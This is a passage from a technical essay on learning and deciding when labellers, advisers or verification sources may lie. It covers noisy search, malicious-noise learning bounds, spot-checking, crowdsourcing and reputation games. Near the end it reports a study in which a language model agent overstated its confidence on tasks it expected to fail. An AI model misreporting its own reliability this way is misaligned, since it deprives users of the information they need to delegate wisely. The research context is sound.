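This is negative if b is above 25%. The agent could instead plan for two lies and wait until three answers agree. It would then get at least 3 if the source has one lie and 2 if it has two, or 3 − b on average. This plan is better whenever b, the chance of a second lie, is above 1/15, or about 7%.

The agent does not need to estimate how many lies the source can tell if it can recognise the right answer. Disser and Kratsch give a method for searching n items that needs at most 2 log₂ n + 4k comparisons, where k is the number of lies, and the agent does not need to know k. For a million items and one lie, that is about 44 comparisons, compared with 25 for an agent that knows the limit. The method rechecks earlier answers as it searches, so the source has to keep lying to hold it on a wrong path. The search stops when a comparison shows that it has found the item,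 and Disser and Kratsch assume that this result is never false.

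## Learning from a labeller who may be malicious

An agent that handles invoices every day could ask about each one, but learning a rule to separate genuine invoices from fraudulent ones would save effort. To learn the rule, it needs examples with their correct categories. Machine-learning researchers call these categories labels and whoever supplies them a label oracle. In the survey *Active Learning*, Hino (2020) avoids the word "oracle" because it implies that the labels are always right.

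In passive learning, the learner is given labelled examples, while in active learning it chooses which examples to have labelled. Unlabelled examples are usually easy to get, and the learner may choose from them as they arrive in a stream or from a stored pool. It may also make up its own examples and ask for their labels.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 invoices sorted by risk score, and every invoice from some position onward is fraudulent. Binary search finds this cut-off with ten labels instead of 1,000. Hino explains that, in general, a passive learner needs about 1/ε labels to find a cut-off that misclassifies a share ε of the examples, while an active learner needs about log(1/ε).

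### One lie in a binary search

Suppose the frauds begin at invoice 301. The learner first asks about invoice 500, and the labeller falsely calls it genuine. The learner rules out every cut-off up to 500, including the right one. It spends its other questions on invoices above 500, which the labeller truthfully calls fraudulent, and settles on a cut-off of 501. Its rule will pass 200 fraudulent invoices at a cost of 30 each, or 6,000 in total. The learner has no reason to suspect a lie, because every answer it heard fits the rule.

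The same lie would not hurt a passive learner that had all 1,000 labels and chose the cut-off that contradicts the fewest of them. The right cut-off contradicts one label, and every other cut-off contradicts at least two.

An active learner is also vulnerable because it asks so few questions, most of them near the boundary. A labeller who can falsify 1% of the 1,000 labels can tell ten lies. Ten lies can shift the passive learner's cut-off by only a few places, but they are enough to falsify every answer in a binary search.

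One remedy is to use the search strategies for a known lie budget, and another is to discard rules more slowly. In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) keep a candidate rule until its record is clearly worse than the best one's. Their learner asks about each example with a probability p that depends on how much the remaining rules disagree about it, and weights any label it receives by 1/p, so that its estimate of each rule's error is correct on average. As long as p never falls below a fixed minimum, the learner will eventually find the best rule in its class, even if no rule in the class fits all the labels.

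In one of their experiments, a learner telling handwritten 3s from 5s did about as well as one that saw every label, while asking for fewer than a third of them. On five other data sets, a simpler version asked for 40% to 82% of the labels. Its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower than with full labelling to 0.8 points higher. These were standard data sets, so the experiments measure how many labels the method saves, not how well it resists a malicious labeller.

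A labeller can also waste the agent's questions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes how noisy examples cause problems for learners that ask about anything they are unsure of. If an example's label is random, with either label equally likely, no rule can predict it better than chance, so asking about it can't improve the learner's predictions for that example. But the learner stays unsure and keeps asking.

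### What the adversary can corrupt

Learning theorists distinguish several kinds of false label:

- With independent noise, as in the noisy binary search, each answer has a separate chance γ of being wrong.
- With persistent noise, the labeller repeats the same answer whenever the learner asks about the same example, even if the original mistake was an accident.
- With bounded noise, each example has its own chance of a false label, up to a limit η below one half.
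- With adversarial label noise, an adversary chooses which examples get false labels, up to a share η of all examples. The examples themselves are real.
- With malicious noise, each example has a probability η of coming from the adversary, who makes up both the example and its label.

A bribed clerk who marks some fraudulent invoices as genuine produces adversarial label noise. If the fraudster can also slip invented invoices into the files, the noise is malicious. In the standard malicious model, the adversary knows the correct rule, can see the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power. In the nasty noise model, the adversary is even stronger and can see the whole clean data set before choosing what to replace.

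Many learners can reach any desired accuracy under independent noise if the noise rate is below one half. Under malicious and nasty noise, however, the noise rate limits how accurate a learner can become, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains.

### Repeating the question

If the noise is independent, the learner can ask for each label r times and take the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong is at most e^(−2r(1/2 − γ)²). To keep the total chance of a wrong label among n examples below δ, the learner needs this to be at most δ/n, so

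r = ln(n/δ) / (2(1/2 − γ)²)

*S²* (Dasarathy, Nowak and Zhu, 2015) uses this formula to adapt active learners designed for a truthful labeller. If the original learner fails with probability at most δ, the adapted one fails with probability at most 2δ. With γ = 0.3, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, r is about 124, so a binary search that needs ten labels asks about 1,240 times. Each label takes about 31 askings at γ = 0.1 and about 2,000 at γ = 0.45.

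This is more than the agent needs. The search uses only ten labels, so the agent can replace n with 10, which lowers r to 67 and the total to 670. The noisy binary search covered earlier needs only about 97 questions, according to Gu and Xu's formula.

Repeating a query doesn't help when the noise is persistent, because the learner gets the same answer each time. Each label still has a 30% chance of being false, and all ten labels in the search are right only about 3% of the time.

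If the persistent errors fall on invoices at random, the learner can ask about 124 neighbouring invoices once each. The majority answer is reliable unless the cut-off falls among them, so the learner can locate the cut-off approximately but not exactly. A liar can defeat this method by lying about every invoice in the neighbourhood. If he calls invoices 301 to 500 genuine, he gives the same answers an honest labeller would give if the frauds began at 501.

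### Lies about a limited set of examples

Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues study persistent lies in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997). In a membership query, the learner asks for the label of one example, possibly one it made up. In their model, an adversary picks a limited set of examples on which the labeller either lies or says "I don't know".

The learner also has a reliable source. In an equivalence query, the learner can propose a complete rule to this source, which either confirms the rule or returns an example that the rule gets wrong. For an accounts agent, the source could be an auditor who reviews the agent's rule and points out an invoice it misclassifies.

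With this help, the learner can recover the exact rule for any class of rules that meets two conditions. The class must be efficiently learnable from truthful answers, and adding a few exceptions to a rule must give another rule in the class that isn't much more complicated. The idea is to treat the lies as exceptions:

1. The labeller's answers describe the right rule plus some exceptions. The agent runs a learner designed for truthful answers, which tries to learn that combination.
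2. When the learner proposes a rule, the agent shows it to the reliable source. If the source confirms the rule, the agent stops.
3. Otherwise, the agent checks the labeller's answer for the misclassified example. If the labeller and the source agree, the agent passes the example to the learner and continues.
4. If they disagree, the labeller has lied. The agent records the true label and starts the learner again with that answer corrected.

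Each restart exposes a different lie, so the process ends after a limited number of restarts. Angluin and colleagues show that the result applies to decision trees and other classes.

Missing answers are less of a problem if they occur at random. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (Angluin and Slonim, 1994) considers rules such as "genuine if it has an order number and a receipt, or a contract and a signature". Even if half of the membership queries get no answer, its algorithm finds a rule with m such alternatives and n possible features after an average number of queries proportional to mn². This algorithm too relies on equivalence queries, but learning from equivalence queries alone would take exponential time, so the unreliable labeller is still useful.

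### How much malicious noise a learner can survive

Without a reliable source, there is a limit that no amount of data can overcome. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (first presented in 1988), proved that a learner that wants an error rate below ε can succeed only if the rate of malicious noise is below

ε/(1 + ε)

Their proof constructs two situations in which different rules are right but the learner sees the same data. In a simplified version, 10% of all invoices come from one supplier, who is either honest or a fraudster. The agent has 1,100 labelled invoices, of which the adversary fabricated 100. About 100 of the other 1,000 come from this supplier and have true labels. The adversary's 100 also appear to come from this supplier but have the opposite label.

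The agent sees 100 of the supplier's invoices marked genuine and 100 marked fraudulent, and it would see the same if the truth were reversed. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 10% of all invoices. The adversary needed a share of 100/1,100, or about 9.1%, which is ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 0.1. Asking for more labels on this supplier's invoices doesn't help, because they will still split evenly.

Learning is possible when the noise rate is just below the limit, but it takes many examples. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1999) show in *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* that if the noise rate is Δ below the limit, the number of examples needed includes a term that grows as ε/Δ². Ignoring constants, this term for ε = 0.1 is 1,000 at one percentage point below the limit and 100,000 at a tenth of a point below.

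The learner can do better by making some of its decisions at random. In the example, an agent that tossed a coin for each of the supplier's invoices would misclassify 5% of all invoices on average, whatever the correct labels were. More generally, if the malicious noise rate is η, the best error rate a fixed rule can guarantee is about η/(1 − η). Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that a randomised rule can halve this. Earlier learners that used a reasonable number of examples had reduced the error only to 6/7 of the fixed rule's.

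| Type of noise, at rate η | Best guaranteed error with a fixed rule | Best guaranteed error with a randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | Half of η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty | 2η | 1.5η, or η if the learner knows how clean examples are distributed |
| Adversarial label noise | 2η | η |

Blanc also proves that no single algorithm can achieve the best result for both malicious noise and adversarial label noise, so the choice of corruption model matters here too. These results are about passive learning and count every mistake equally, but the accounts agent needs to be 75% sure before it pays. It should therefore hold the disputed supplier's invoices instead of tossing a coin to decide whether to pay them.

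Kearns and Li's limit applies to learners that must cope with any distribution of examples. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024) presents an algorithm for learning linear rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. The noise rate it tolerates doesn't shrink as the target error does. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) achieves this for linear rules that use only a few of the available features. It attributes the recent progress to the assumptions that clean examples rarely take extreme values and that they keep some distance from the boundary. The second assumption means the adversary has no real borderline examples to dispute.

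A learner also tolerates much less malicious noise if it sees examples from only one category. Suppose an invoice counts as genuine if it has every feature in a certain set, chosen from 21 possible features. Kearns and Li prove that a learner trained only on genuine examples can tolerate malicious noise only below ε/20, which is 0.5% for ε = 0.1, because the adversary needs to fake only one rare kind of genuine invoice among many equally rare ones. A company that trains a fraud detector only on invoices it has approved could be vulnerable to this.

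### How many labels the learner needs

Even random noise can remove most of the advantage of asking selectively. Suppose the best rule in the learner's class misclassifies a share η of the examples, and the learner wants to come within ε of that error rate. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an active learner needs a number of labels that grows at least as fast as

d × η²/ε²

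Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of rules is by the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs, d is 1. The proof applies when d is more than 1, η is at most 1/4 and ε is at most half of η. It improves on a 2006 result by Matti Kääriäinen that lacked the factor d.

The proof uses one very common example with an obvious label and d − 1 rare ones whose labels are like tosses of slightly biased coins. For most of these coins, the learner has to work out separately which way the coin is biased, and smaller biases take more tosses to detect.

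If η is 10%, reducing ε from 2% to 1% raises η²/ε² from 25 to 100. For passive learning, the corresponding figure is η/ε², which is 1,000 at ε = 1%. Active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of ten here, but it can no longer reduce it from 1/ε to log(1/ε). That larger reduction is possible only if the agent doesn't need accuracy much finer than the noise. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) proves a similar limit for rules that apply one cut-off to one feature. Achieving an error at most 1.1 times the best possible takes a number of labels proportional to 1/0.1², or 100.

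Researchers have disagreed about how much active learning helps when the labels can be arbitrary, but their findings are compatible. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) describes earlier work as showing that, in general, active learning can't do much better than passive learning. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that for every class of rules, the main term in the number of labels needed is smaller for active learning than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate, η. The saving is large if the best rule is wrong 1% of the time and small if it is wrong 40% of the time, but in both cases the number of labels still grows as 1/ε².

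### Learning in a narrowing band

Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, give an efficient active learner that withstands malicious noise. It learns linear rules in which the threshold is zero, so an example's category depends only on whether its weighted total is positive or negative. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. Start with a rough rule whose weights point in broadly the right direction, meaning less than 90 degrees from those of the right rule.
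2. Collect unlabelled examples and keep only those in a narrow band around the current rule's boundary.
3. Give each of these examples a credibility score between 0 and 1. The scores must leave most of the examples in place, while limiting how widely the examples spread in directions close to the current rule's.
4. Choose examples at random in proportion to their scores, and ask for their labels.
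5. Among rules close to the current one, find one with nearly the lowest hinge loss. This is a penalty that is zero for examples well on the correct side of the boundary and grows steadily the further an example lies towards the wrong side.
6. Make the band narrower by a constant factor and go back to step 2, using the new rule. About log(1/ε) rounds bring the error down to ε.

The learner can ignore examples outside the band because nearly all the rules still under consideration give the same labels there. It also needs only moderate accuracy inside the band. If the band holds 2% of the examples, a 10% error rate within it adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall error.

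The adversary can concentrate his lies in the band too. If he can falsify 1% of all labels, up to 5% of the labels in the band are false when it holds 20% of the examples, and up to half are false when it holds 2%. The learner has to reach its target before too many of the band's labels are false, so the proof requires η to be below Cε, where C is a constant. Kearns and Li's limit is also roughly proportional to ε, so only the constant could be improved. But Awasthi and colleagues prove only that a suitable C exists, so an agent can't use the theorem to work out how many lies it can withstand in practice.

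Step 3 guards against invented examples. An adversary could plant one inside the band but extremely far along it, such as an invoice with absurd values in several fields that nearly cancel out. A slight turn of the boundary would then change the example's penalty so much that it could outweigh many honest ones. The step uses no labels, so the learner can screen the examples before it requests any. If the adversary can falsify only labels, the learner can skip this step.

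The proof also assumes that the clean examples follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. This means they are centred on zero and spread equally in every direction, and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution. Invoices probably don't meet these conditions, since they come in clusters and many have identical values. Under these conditions, the best earlier efficient algorithm tolerated malicious noise only up to about ε³ divided by a logarithmic factor.

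There is another reason for caution if the labeller is the adversary. This model assumes that each example's label, true or false, is already fixed when the learner first sees the example. A labeller can break that assumption by waiting to hear which invoices the agent asks about and then lying about all of them.

### Bounds for the active perceptron

*Revisiting Perceptron* (Yan and Zhang, 2017) studies a simpler learner for the same kind of rule. The perceptron, an early learning algorithm, looks at one labelled example at a time and adjusts its weights only when it gets one wrong. In this version, the adjustment reflects the weights across a plane determined by the example, which changes their direction but not their size. The learner asks only about examples on one side of the boundary and a short distance from it, between b/2 and b, and reduces b as it improves. The minimum distance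 ensures that each step makes enough progress on average.

They assume that the examples are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. Under bounded noise, the number of labels needed is then, apart from smaller factors, about

d/(1 − 2η)² × ln(1/ε)

where d is the number of features. They also prove a nearly matching lower limit, so the formula can't be improved much. Compared with truthful labels, the learner needs about 6 times as many labels at η = 0.3 and 100 times as many at η = 0.45. The previous efficient method needed a number of labels that grew as a power of d, and the power itself increased rapidly as η approached one half.

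Under bounded noise, an adversary can choose how unreliable each label is, but every label must still be more likely true than false. A clerk who always lies about one supplier violates this condition. Under adversarial label noise, which allows such a clerk, the perceptron needs only about d × ln(1/ε) labels, but the share of false labels must be below roughly ε divided by a term that grows with the logarithm of d. The perceptron tolerates slightly less noise than the band method, but its running time is about d²/ε, while the band method's is a higher power that nobody has determined exactly.

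### True labels on planted examples

An adversary can interfere with learning even if every label is true. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, studies a learner that has to classify a stream of examples and sees each true label afterwards. The adversary can insert as many examples as he likes, and the learner is never told which ones, so it can't assume that the examples it sees are typical.

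To compensate, the learner may decline to classify an example. Wrong answers always count against it, but declining counts only if the example was natural. With a cut-off rule and truthful labels, the learner can answer when all the remaining cut-offs agree and decline when they don't. Because the labels are true, planted examples can't make it discard the right cut-off. Heinzler extends this to labels with random errors, where a single label can no longer rule out a cut-off and the learner has to decide how much evidence it needs before updating. The guarantee covers cut-offs, and more complicated rules remain an open problem. An accounts agent could use the same approach by passing invoices it is unsure about to a person.

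### Which guarantee applies

In the table, ε is the learner's target error rate, except in the last row, where it is how far the learner's error rate may exceed η, the error rate of the best rule.

| Corruption model | What the learner can achieve | Main conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise at rate γ | Any accuracy, by repeating each question ln(n/δ) / (2(1/2 − γ)²) times | γ below 1/2; fresh errors each time | Dasarathy and colleagues |
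| Persistent lies about a limited set of examples | The exact rule | A second, reliable source that supplies counterexamples | Angluin and colleagues |
| Bounded noise up to η | Any accuracy, with about d/(1 − 2η)² × ln(1/ε) labels | Linear rules; examples spread evenly over a sphere; η below 1/2 | Yan and Zhang |
| Adversarial label noise | Error ε, with a number of labels that grows only with powers of log(1/ε) | Linear rules; log-concave data; η below Cε | Awasthi and colleagues |
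| Malicious noise, favourable data | Error ε, with a number of labels that grows only with powers of log(1/ε) | As above, with screening of planted examples | Awasthi and colleagues |
| Malicious noise, any data | Error below ε only if η is below ε/(1 + ε) | Fixed rules | Kearns and Li |
| Malicious noise, any data | Error of about half of η/(1 − η) | Randomised rules; passive learning | Blanc |
| Planted examples with true labels | Few wrong answers and few needless refusals | The learner may decline to answer; with random label errors, cut-off rules only | Heinzler |
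| Random noise that no rule in the class can fit | Error η + ε, with at least about dη²/ε² labels in the worst case | ε at most η/2 | Beygelzimer and colleagues |

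## Checking answers, adding sources and learning whom to trust

Angluin and colleagues' learner could recover an exact rule from a lying labeller because it also had a reliable source that pointed out its mistakes. An accounts agent can look for similar help by paying to have an answer checked, asking other sources the same question, or keeping a record of who has been right before. An adversary can adapt to any of these methods, which changes their value.

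### The price of a check

Take the phone line again, with a 20% chance of a saboteur (q = 0.2), and suppose he always reverses the truth. A call can turn out in four ways:

| What the agent hears | Invoice is genuine | Invoice is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| "Genuine" | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| "Fraudulent" | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

After the answer "genuine", the invoice is genuine with probability 0.56/0.62, or 90.3%, so the agent pays. A perfect check would save 30 in the other 9.7% of cases, so it is worth 0.097 × 30 = 2.90. After "fraudulent", the invoice is genuine with probability 0.14/0.38, or 36.8%, so the agent holds. A perfect check would let it pay the genuine invoices and earn 10 on each, so it is worth 0.368 × 10 = 3.68. The check is worth more after "fraudulent", even though paying a fraudulent invoice costs three times as much as holding a genuine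 one, because the agent is wrong almost four times as often when it holds.

These two figures also determine whether the agent should phone at all. If a check costs less than 2.90, the agent would want one after either answer, so it should skip the call and just check. If a check costs more than 3.68, the agent should phone and never check, which is worth 7 − 16 × 0.2 = 3.8. Between these two costs, the agent should phone first and check only if the answer is "fraudulent". At a price of 3.3, this earns 3.95 before the cost of the call, only slightly more than the 3.8 for the call alone or the 3.7 for the check alone.

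A check that is wrong 5% of the time is worth 2.31 after "genuine" and 2.55 after "fraudulent". Its errors also have to be unrelated to the saboteur's lies, so calling the number printed on an invoice doesn't verify the invoice if the fraudster put the number there.

### An adversary who expects a check

A saboteur with nothing to lose keeps lying even if he knows the agent will check. If checks cost 1 and the agent checks every answer of "genuine", a lie about a fraud does only 1 of harm instead of 30, but telling the truth would do no more harm than that. So 2.90 and 3.68 still hold for him. They are also upper limits, since any truth he tells makes a check less valuable.

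Most liars lose something if they are caught, so checking only some of their answers can deter them. Suppose the saboteur gains 30 from an unchecked lie about a fraud and 10 from an unchecked lie about a genuine invoice, and loses 90 if the agent catches him. If the agent checks a share α of the "genuine" answers, the saboteur gains on average from lying about a fraud only if 30(1 − α) is more than 90α, which means α is below a quarter. By the same calculation, he gains from lying about a genuine invoice only if the agent checks less than a tenth of the "fraudulent" answers. If the agent checks at rates just above these, the saboteur always tells the truth. If each check costs 1, checking costs about 0.2 per invoice and the agent earns 6.8, compared with 6 if it checked every invoice and 3.8 if it checked none.

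These checking rates are hard to sustain. Once the saboteur tells the truth, every check confirms what he said, so the agent is tempted to stop checking and save the money. If it does, he starts lying again. If the agent can't commit to its checking rates, then in equilibrium he lies about roughly 38% of frauds and 22% of genuine invoices, just enough to make each check worth its price. The agent then earns 6.0, no more than if it had checked everything. A long run of checks that find no lies is therefore a poor reason to stop checking, because the checks may be keeping the source honest.

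### Asking several sources

Suppose the agent can ask three sources and knows that at most one is corrupt. The majority is then always right, so asking all three is worth 7 − 3c, where c is the cost of each question. This is the same as the value of asking one source three times when it can lie at most once. If one of the three is in fact corrupt and the agent asks a single source at random, it has a one in three chance of picking the corrupt one, so the answer is worth 7 − 16/3 − c, or about 1.67 − c. Asking all three is better whenever c is low enough to make asking worthwhile.

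As before, the agent can stop if the first two answers agree. A corrupt source that always lies makes them disagree two-thirds of the time, so the agent asks 2.67 times on average. A perfect check is then the better option if it uses fewer resources than asking 2.67 times.

The agent often doesn't know a firm limit on the number of corrupt sources. If each of the three has an independent 20% chance of being corrupt, the majority answer is wrong 10.4% of the time and is worth 5.3. A single source is worth 3.8, so the second and third together add about 1.5.

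This gain disappears when the sources copy from the same place. If all three look up the same supplier database, and there is a 20% chance that someone has tampered with it, their joint answer is worth 3.8 again and the agent needed to ask only one of them. Treating the sources as independent would also make the agent too confident, as it would with repeated answers from one source.

Partial copying can be worse. Suppose two of the three sources repeat the same bulletin, so there are only two origins, and one of them is corrupt. If the corrupt origin always contradicts the honest one, the agent hears two opposing claims and can't tell which to believe, so the answers are worth nothing. A majority vote would follow the bulletin whether or not it was honest. The agent should count origins rather than sources, and it should find the sources itself, because three references supplied by a fraudster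 count as only one origin.

Collusion has the same effect without any copying. If the saboteur controls at least two of the three sources with probability p, the majority is worth 7 − 16p, the same as a single call with q = p. Adding sources makes the vote safer only if it makes the saboteur less likely to control a majority. It may be hard to corrupt many of a company's own staff, but one person can open fifty email accounts in an afternoon.

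### Crowds in which some labellers are bad

The same problem arises when a learner buys labels from a crowd of workers. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) study a large pool of labellers in which some are perfect and the rest can behave in any way.

Suppose 70% of labellers are perfect. The obvious method is to ask several random labellers about each example and take the majority answer. Getting every label right this way requires more votes per example as the data set grows. By the formula used earlier for repeated questions, the number rises from about 124 for 1,000 examples to about 210 for a million. Fewer votes would leave a few wrong labels, and most efficient learning methods can't tolerate even a few when the errors cluster on particular examples.

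Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by combining labelling with learning. Their algorithm needs only a constant number of labels per example on average, however large the data set is, and asks each labeller about only one example. It works for any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from truthful labels, if the perfect labellers outnumber the others by a clear margin.

If fewer than half of the labellers are perfect, voting can't work on its own, because the others may all give the same wrong answers. The learner then also needs an expert to answer a few questions correctly. Awasthi and colleagues call these questions golden queries. If 40% of the labellers are perfect, one golden query is enough. In general, if a share α are perfect, the algorithm uses at most 2/α golden queries, or 20 when only 10% are perfect. So few are needed because each expert answer also tests the labellers.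 If 40 labellers call an invoice fraudulent, 60 call it genuine, and the expert says it is fraudulent, the learner can discard all 60.

Even when every labeller makes mistakes, the learner can pick out the better ones. Suppose that at least half of the labellers follow rules that are wrong on at most 5% of examples, and the rest follow rules that are wrong on at least 20%. Two good labellers then disagree on at most 10% of examples, while a good one and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. Awasthi and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can, with high probability, separate the groups by comparing labellers with one another. Their proof requires the bad labellers' error rate to be at least four times the limit for good ones, so it doesn't cover a saboteur who is wrong on 8% of examples and chooses the ones that matter most.

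### Buying advice without ever learning the truth

The crowd methods assume that every label costs the same, but advisers may charge different prices. *MADDM* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2023) gives a method for a series of yes-or-no decisions in which the agent never finds out whether it was right. In one example, a lender earns $90 if a $1,000 loan is repaid and loses $1,000 if it isn't. The lender has to be about 92% sure of repayment before lending, so it may need several opinions.

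1. For each adviser, the agent keeps a count of answers it thinks were right and a count of those it thinks were wrong. Both start at 1.
2. Before each purchase, it draws a possible reliability for each adviser at random, from a distribution based on the counts. An adviser with a short record has a wide distribution, so newcomers sometimes draw high values and get a chance to prove themselves.
3. It estimates what each adviser's answer would add, subtracts the price, and buys the best one. It then updates its probabilities and repeats this step until no adviser is worth the price.
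4. It combines the answers, giving more weight to advisers with better records, and decides. It then uses its own conclusion to mark each adviser right or wrong.

In simulations, this method earned more than either of two combinations of earlier methods in almost every setting. However, the estimate in step 3 depends on how far an answer would move the agent's probability, multiplied by the stakes, so the method may buy answers that can't change the decision.

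Step 4 is a bigger weakness against an adversary. If two of three advisers collude, the agent sides with them, marks them right and marks the honest adviser wrong. It then gives their lies more weight in its next decision. Occasionally checking answers against the truth would break this cycle, for the same reason that a golden query helps a crowd.

### When a good record is an investment

A check can be worth far more than its effect on one invoice. Suppose that whoever answers the first question, either the clerk or a saboteur who reverses every answer, stays on the line for ten more invoices. Checking the first answer reveals which of them it is. The agent then earns an average of 5.6 on each later invoice (7 if it is the clerk, and 0 if it is the saboteur and the agent ignores him), compared with 3.8 if it doesn't know. Over the ten invoices, the check is worth an extra 18.

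A saboteur who understands this won't lie on the first call. Sobel analysed this situation, in which an enemy may tell the truth for a while to build a reputation, then use that reputation to do more damage.

A version with two invoices shows when a saboteur does more damage by waiting to lie. Let the second invoice be w times as large as the first, with q = 0.2 as before, and suppose the truth about the first comes out before the second arrives. If the saboteur lies on the first call, he exposes himself and the agent ignores him afterwards. If he tells the truth, the agent still trusts the line, and he can lower the agent's average payoff on the second invoice from 0 to −9w by reversing the truth on that call. A lie about the first invoice costs the agent 10 if the invoice is genuine and 30 if it is fraudulent. So he tells the truth about a genuine first invoice if 9w is more than 10, and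 about a fraudulent one if 9w is more than 30.

| Size of the second invoice | What the saboteur does on the first call | Agent's average payoff on the first invoice | Agent's average payoff on the second invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Lies | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Twice as large | Lies only about a fraud | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Ten times as large | Tells the truth | 7.0 | 38 |

In the last row, a correct first answer is no evidence of honesty, because the clerk and the saboteur would both have given it. Checking the second invoice after the answer "genuine" would be worth 29, ten times the earlier figure, but an agent that expects saboteurs to lie every time would conclude that the line was safe and the check worthless. If the saboteur expects the agent to check all large invoices, waiting to lie about a large one gains him much less, and he may as well lie about the small ones.

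Now suppose the line is much less trustworthy, with q = 0.6, and the second invoice is again ten times as large. A single call to this line is worth nothing. If the saboteur always told the truth on the first call, the agent would still put the chance of a saboteur at 60% and would ignore the second call, so he would gain nothing by telling the truth. If he always lied on the first call, a correct answer would prove that the clerk was there, so he would do better to answer correctly. In equilibrium he randomizes, telling the truth on the first call about 52% of the time. A correct answer then lowers the chance of a saboteur to 7/16, which makes the agent indifferent between trusting and ignoring the second call. The agent trusts that call just often enough to make the saboteur indifferent between lying and telling the truth on the first.

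The first answer is now false only 29% of the time, so the first call is worth 7 − 16 × 0.29, or about 2.4. The saboteur is useful at first because it usually answers truthfully while it waits for a chance at a larger betrayal. Sobel's theory uses this reasoning to explain why people keep up long-term arrangements without binding contracts.

### Honest advisers who protect their reputations

Sobel assumed that a friendly adviser always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, drops this assumption and finds that concern for reputation can also make a friend lie.

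Suppose the agent suspects that the clerk earns commission on payments. Clerks on commission say "genuine" more often than honest clerks do, so saying it always lowers the clerk's reputation, even if the invoice turns out to be genuine. An honest clerk who wants the agent to listen to her about future invoices therefore has a reason to call a genuine invoice fraudulent.

In Morris's model, an honest adviser who loses her reputation for honesty also loses influence over the listener. There are two equally likely states, and the adviser's information is right 90% of the time. In the last period, when reputation no longer matters, a message that favours the suspected bias raises the listener's probability that the message is true from 50% to 63% if the adviser has a 50% chance of being honest, and to 83% if that chance is 90%. If the honest adviser cares enough about the future, she avoids the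 suspicious message so often that no information gets through in equilibrium.

Keeping a record of an adviser therefore has three effects in Morris's model. It makes biased advisers behave better for a time, helps the listener tell them from honest ones, and discourages honest advisers from saying what they think. Any of these effects can be the largest. The agent can weaken the third by judging answers against verified facts, not by whether they resemble what a biased source would say. But even in Morris's model, where the listener always learns the truth, a rational listener still unfairly suspects honest advisers whose answers resemble those of biased ones.

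### Do people see the betrayal coming?

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested a game like Sobel's. A sender knew which of two states was true and sent a receiver a report that could be true or false. The receiver chose a number between 0 and 1 to match the state, then learned whether the report was true. The game lasted 20 rounds, and the fifth counted five times as much as each of the others. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's number was from the truth. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time.

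About 27% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. Receivers trusted them too much in that round, and these senders earned more than the others. In equilibrium, every tactic in use would earn the same, and receivers would grow wary of a clean record just before the important round. The theory also predicts that the tactic's use would change if the fifth round counted ten times as much or if only one sender in ten was a machine, but it stayed about equally common in both cases.

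Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by proposing that about three quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely. A coarse receiver assumes that every human sender lies half the time in every round. After four true reports, that receiver is 80% sure of facing a machine and expects only a 10% chance of a lie. The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly but assumes that lies come at random moments. Coarse reasoning among receivers doesn't obviously explain why the share of senders using the tactic dropped to only 5% when the game ended after the fifth round.

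In this experiment every lie was revealed. But an accounts agent usually learns the truth only about invoices it has paid or checked, so a source who falsely calls genuine invoices fraudulent may never be caught. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model this problem over two periods in *The Confidence Game*. An AI agent reports how confident it is about a task, and a user either pays it to do the task or does the work herself. If she does it herself, she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded. A strategic agent that expects to fail can therefore hide its weakness by reporting low confidence, though it more often gains by overstating its confidence.

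One paper proves that honest reporting is never an equilibrium when an agent tells a user how confident it is of completing a task. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report, so a false claim wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation. In an experiment, a language model played the agent and was told its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. By the paper's calculation, this behaviour destroys 68% of what the user could gain from delegating. The user can't recover 71% of that loss, however well she understands the agent's motives, because the reports no longer contain the information she would need.

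### Learning from results that someone has altered

An agent that makes the same kind of choice many times can also learn from the results. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of K options, called arms, and sees only that arm's result. Its regret is how much less it earns in total than it would have earned by always picking the best arm.

Suppose the agent sends each of 10,000 invoices to one of two verification services. Service A is right 90% of the time and service B 70%, but the agent doesn't know this. A common method is to alternate between them and permanently drop the one with the lower observed success rate once the gap between their rates exceeds the sum of their margins of error. After n trials of each service, each margin is roughly √(ln T / n), where T is the total number of invoices. If nobody falsifies the results, the agent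 would drop B after about 920 trials of each, having made about 180 avoidable mistakes.

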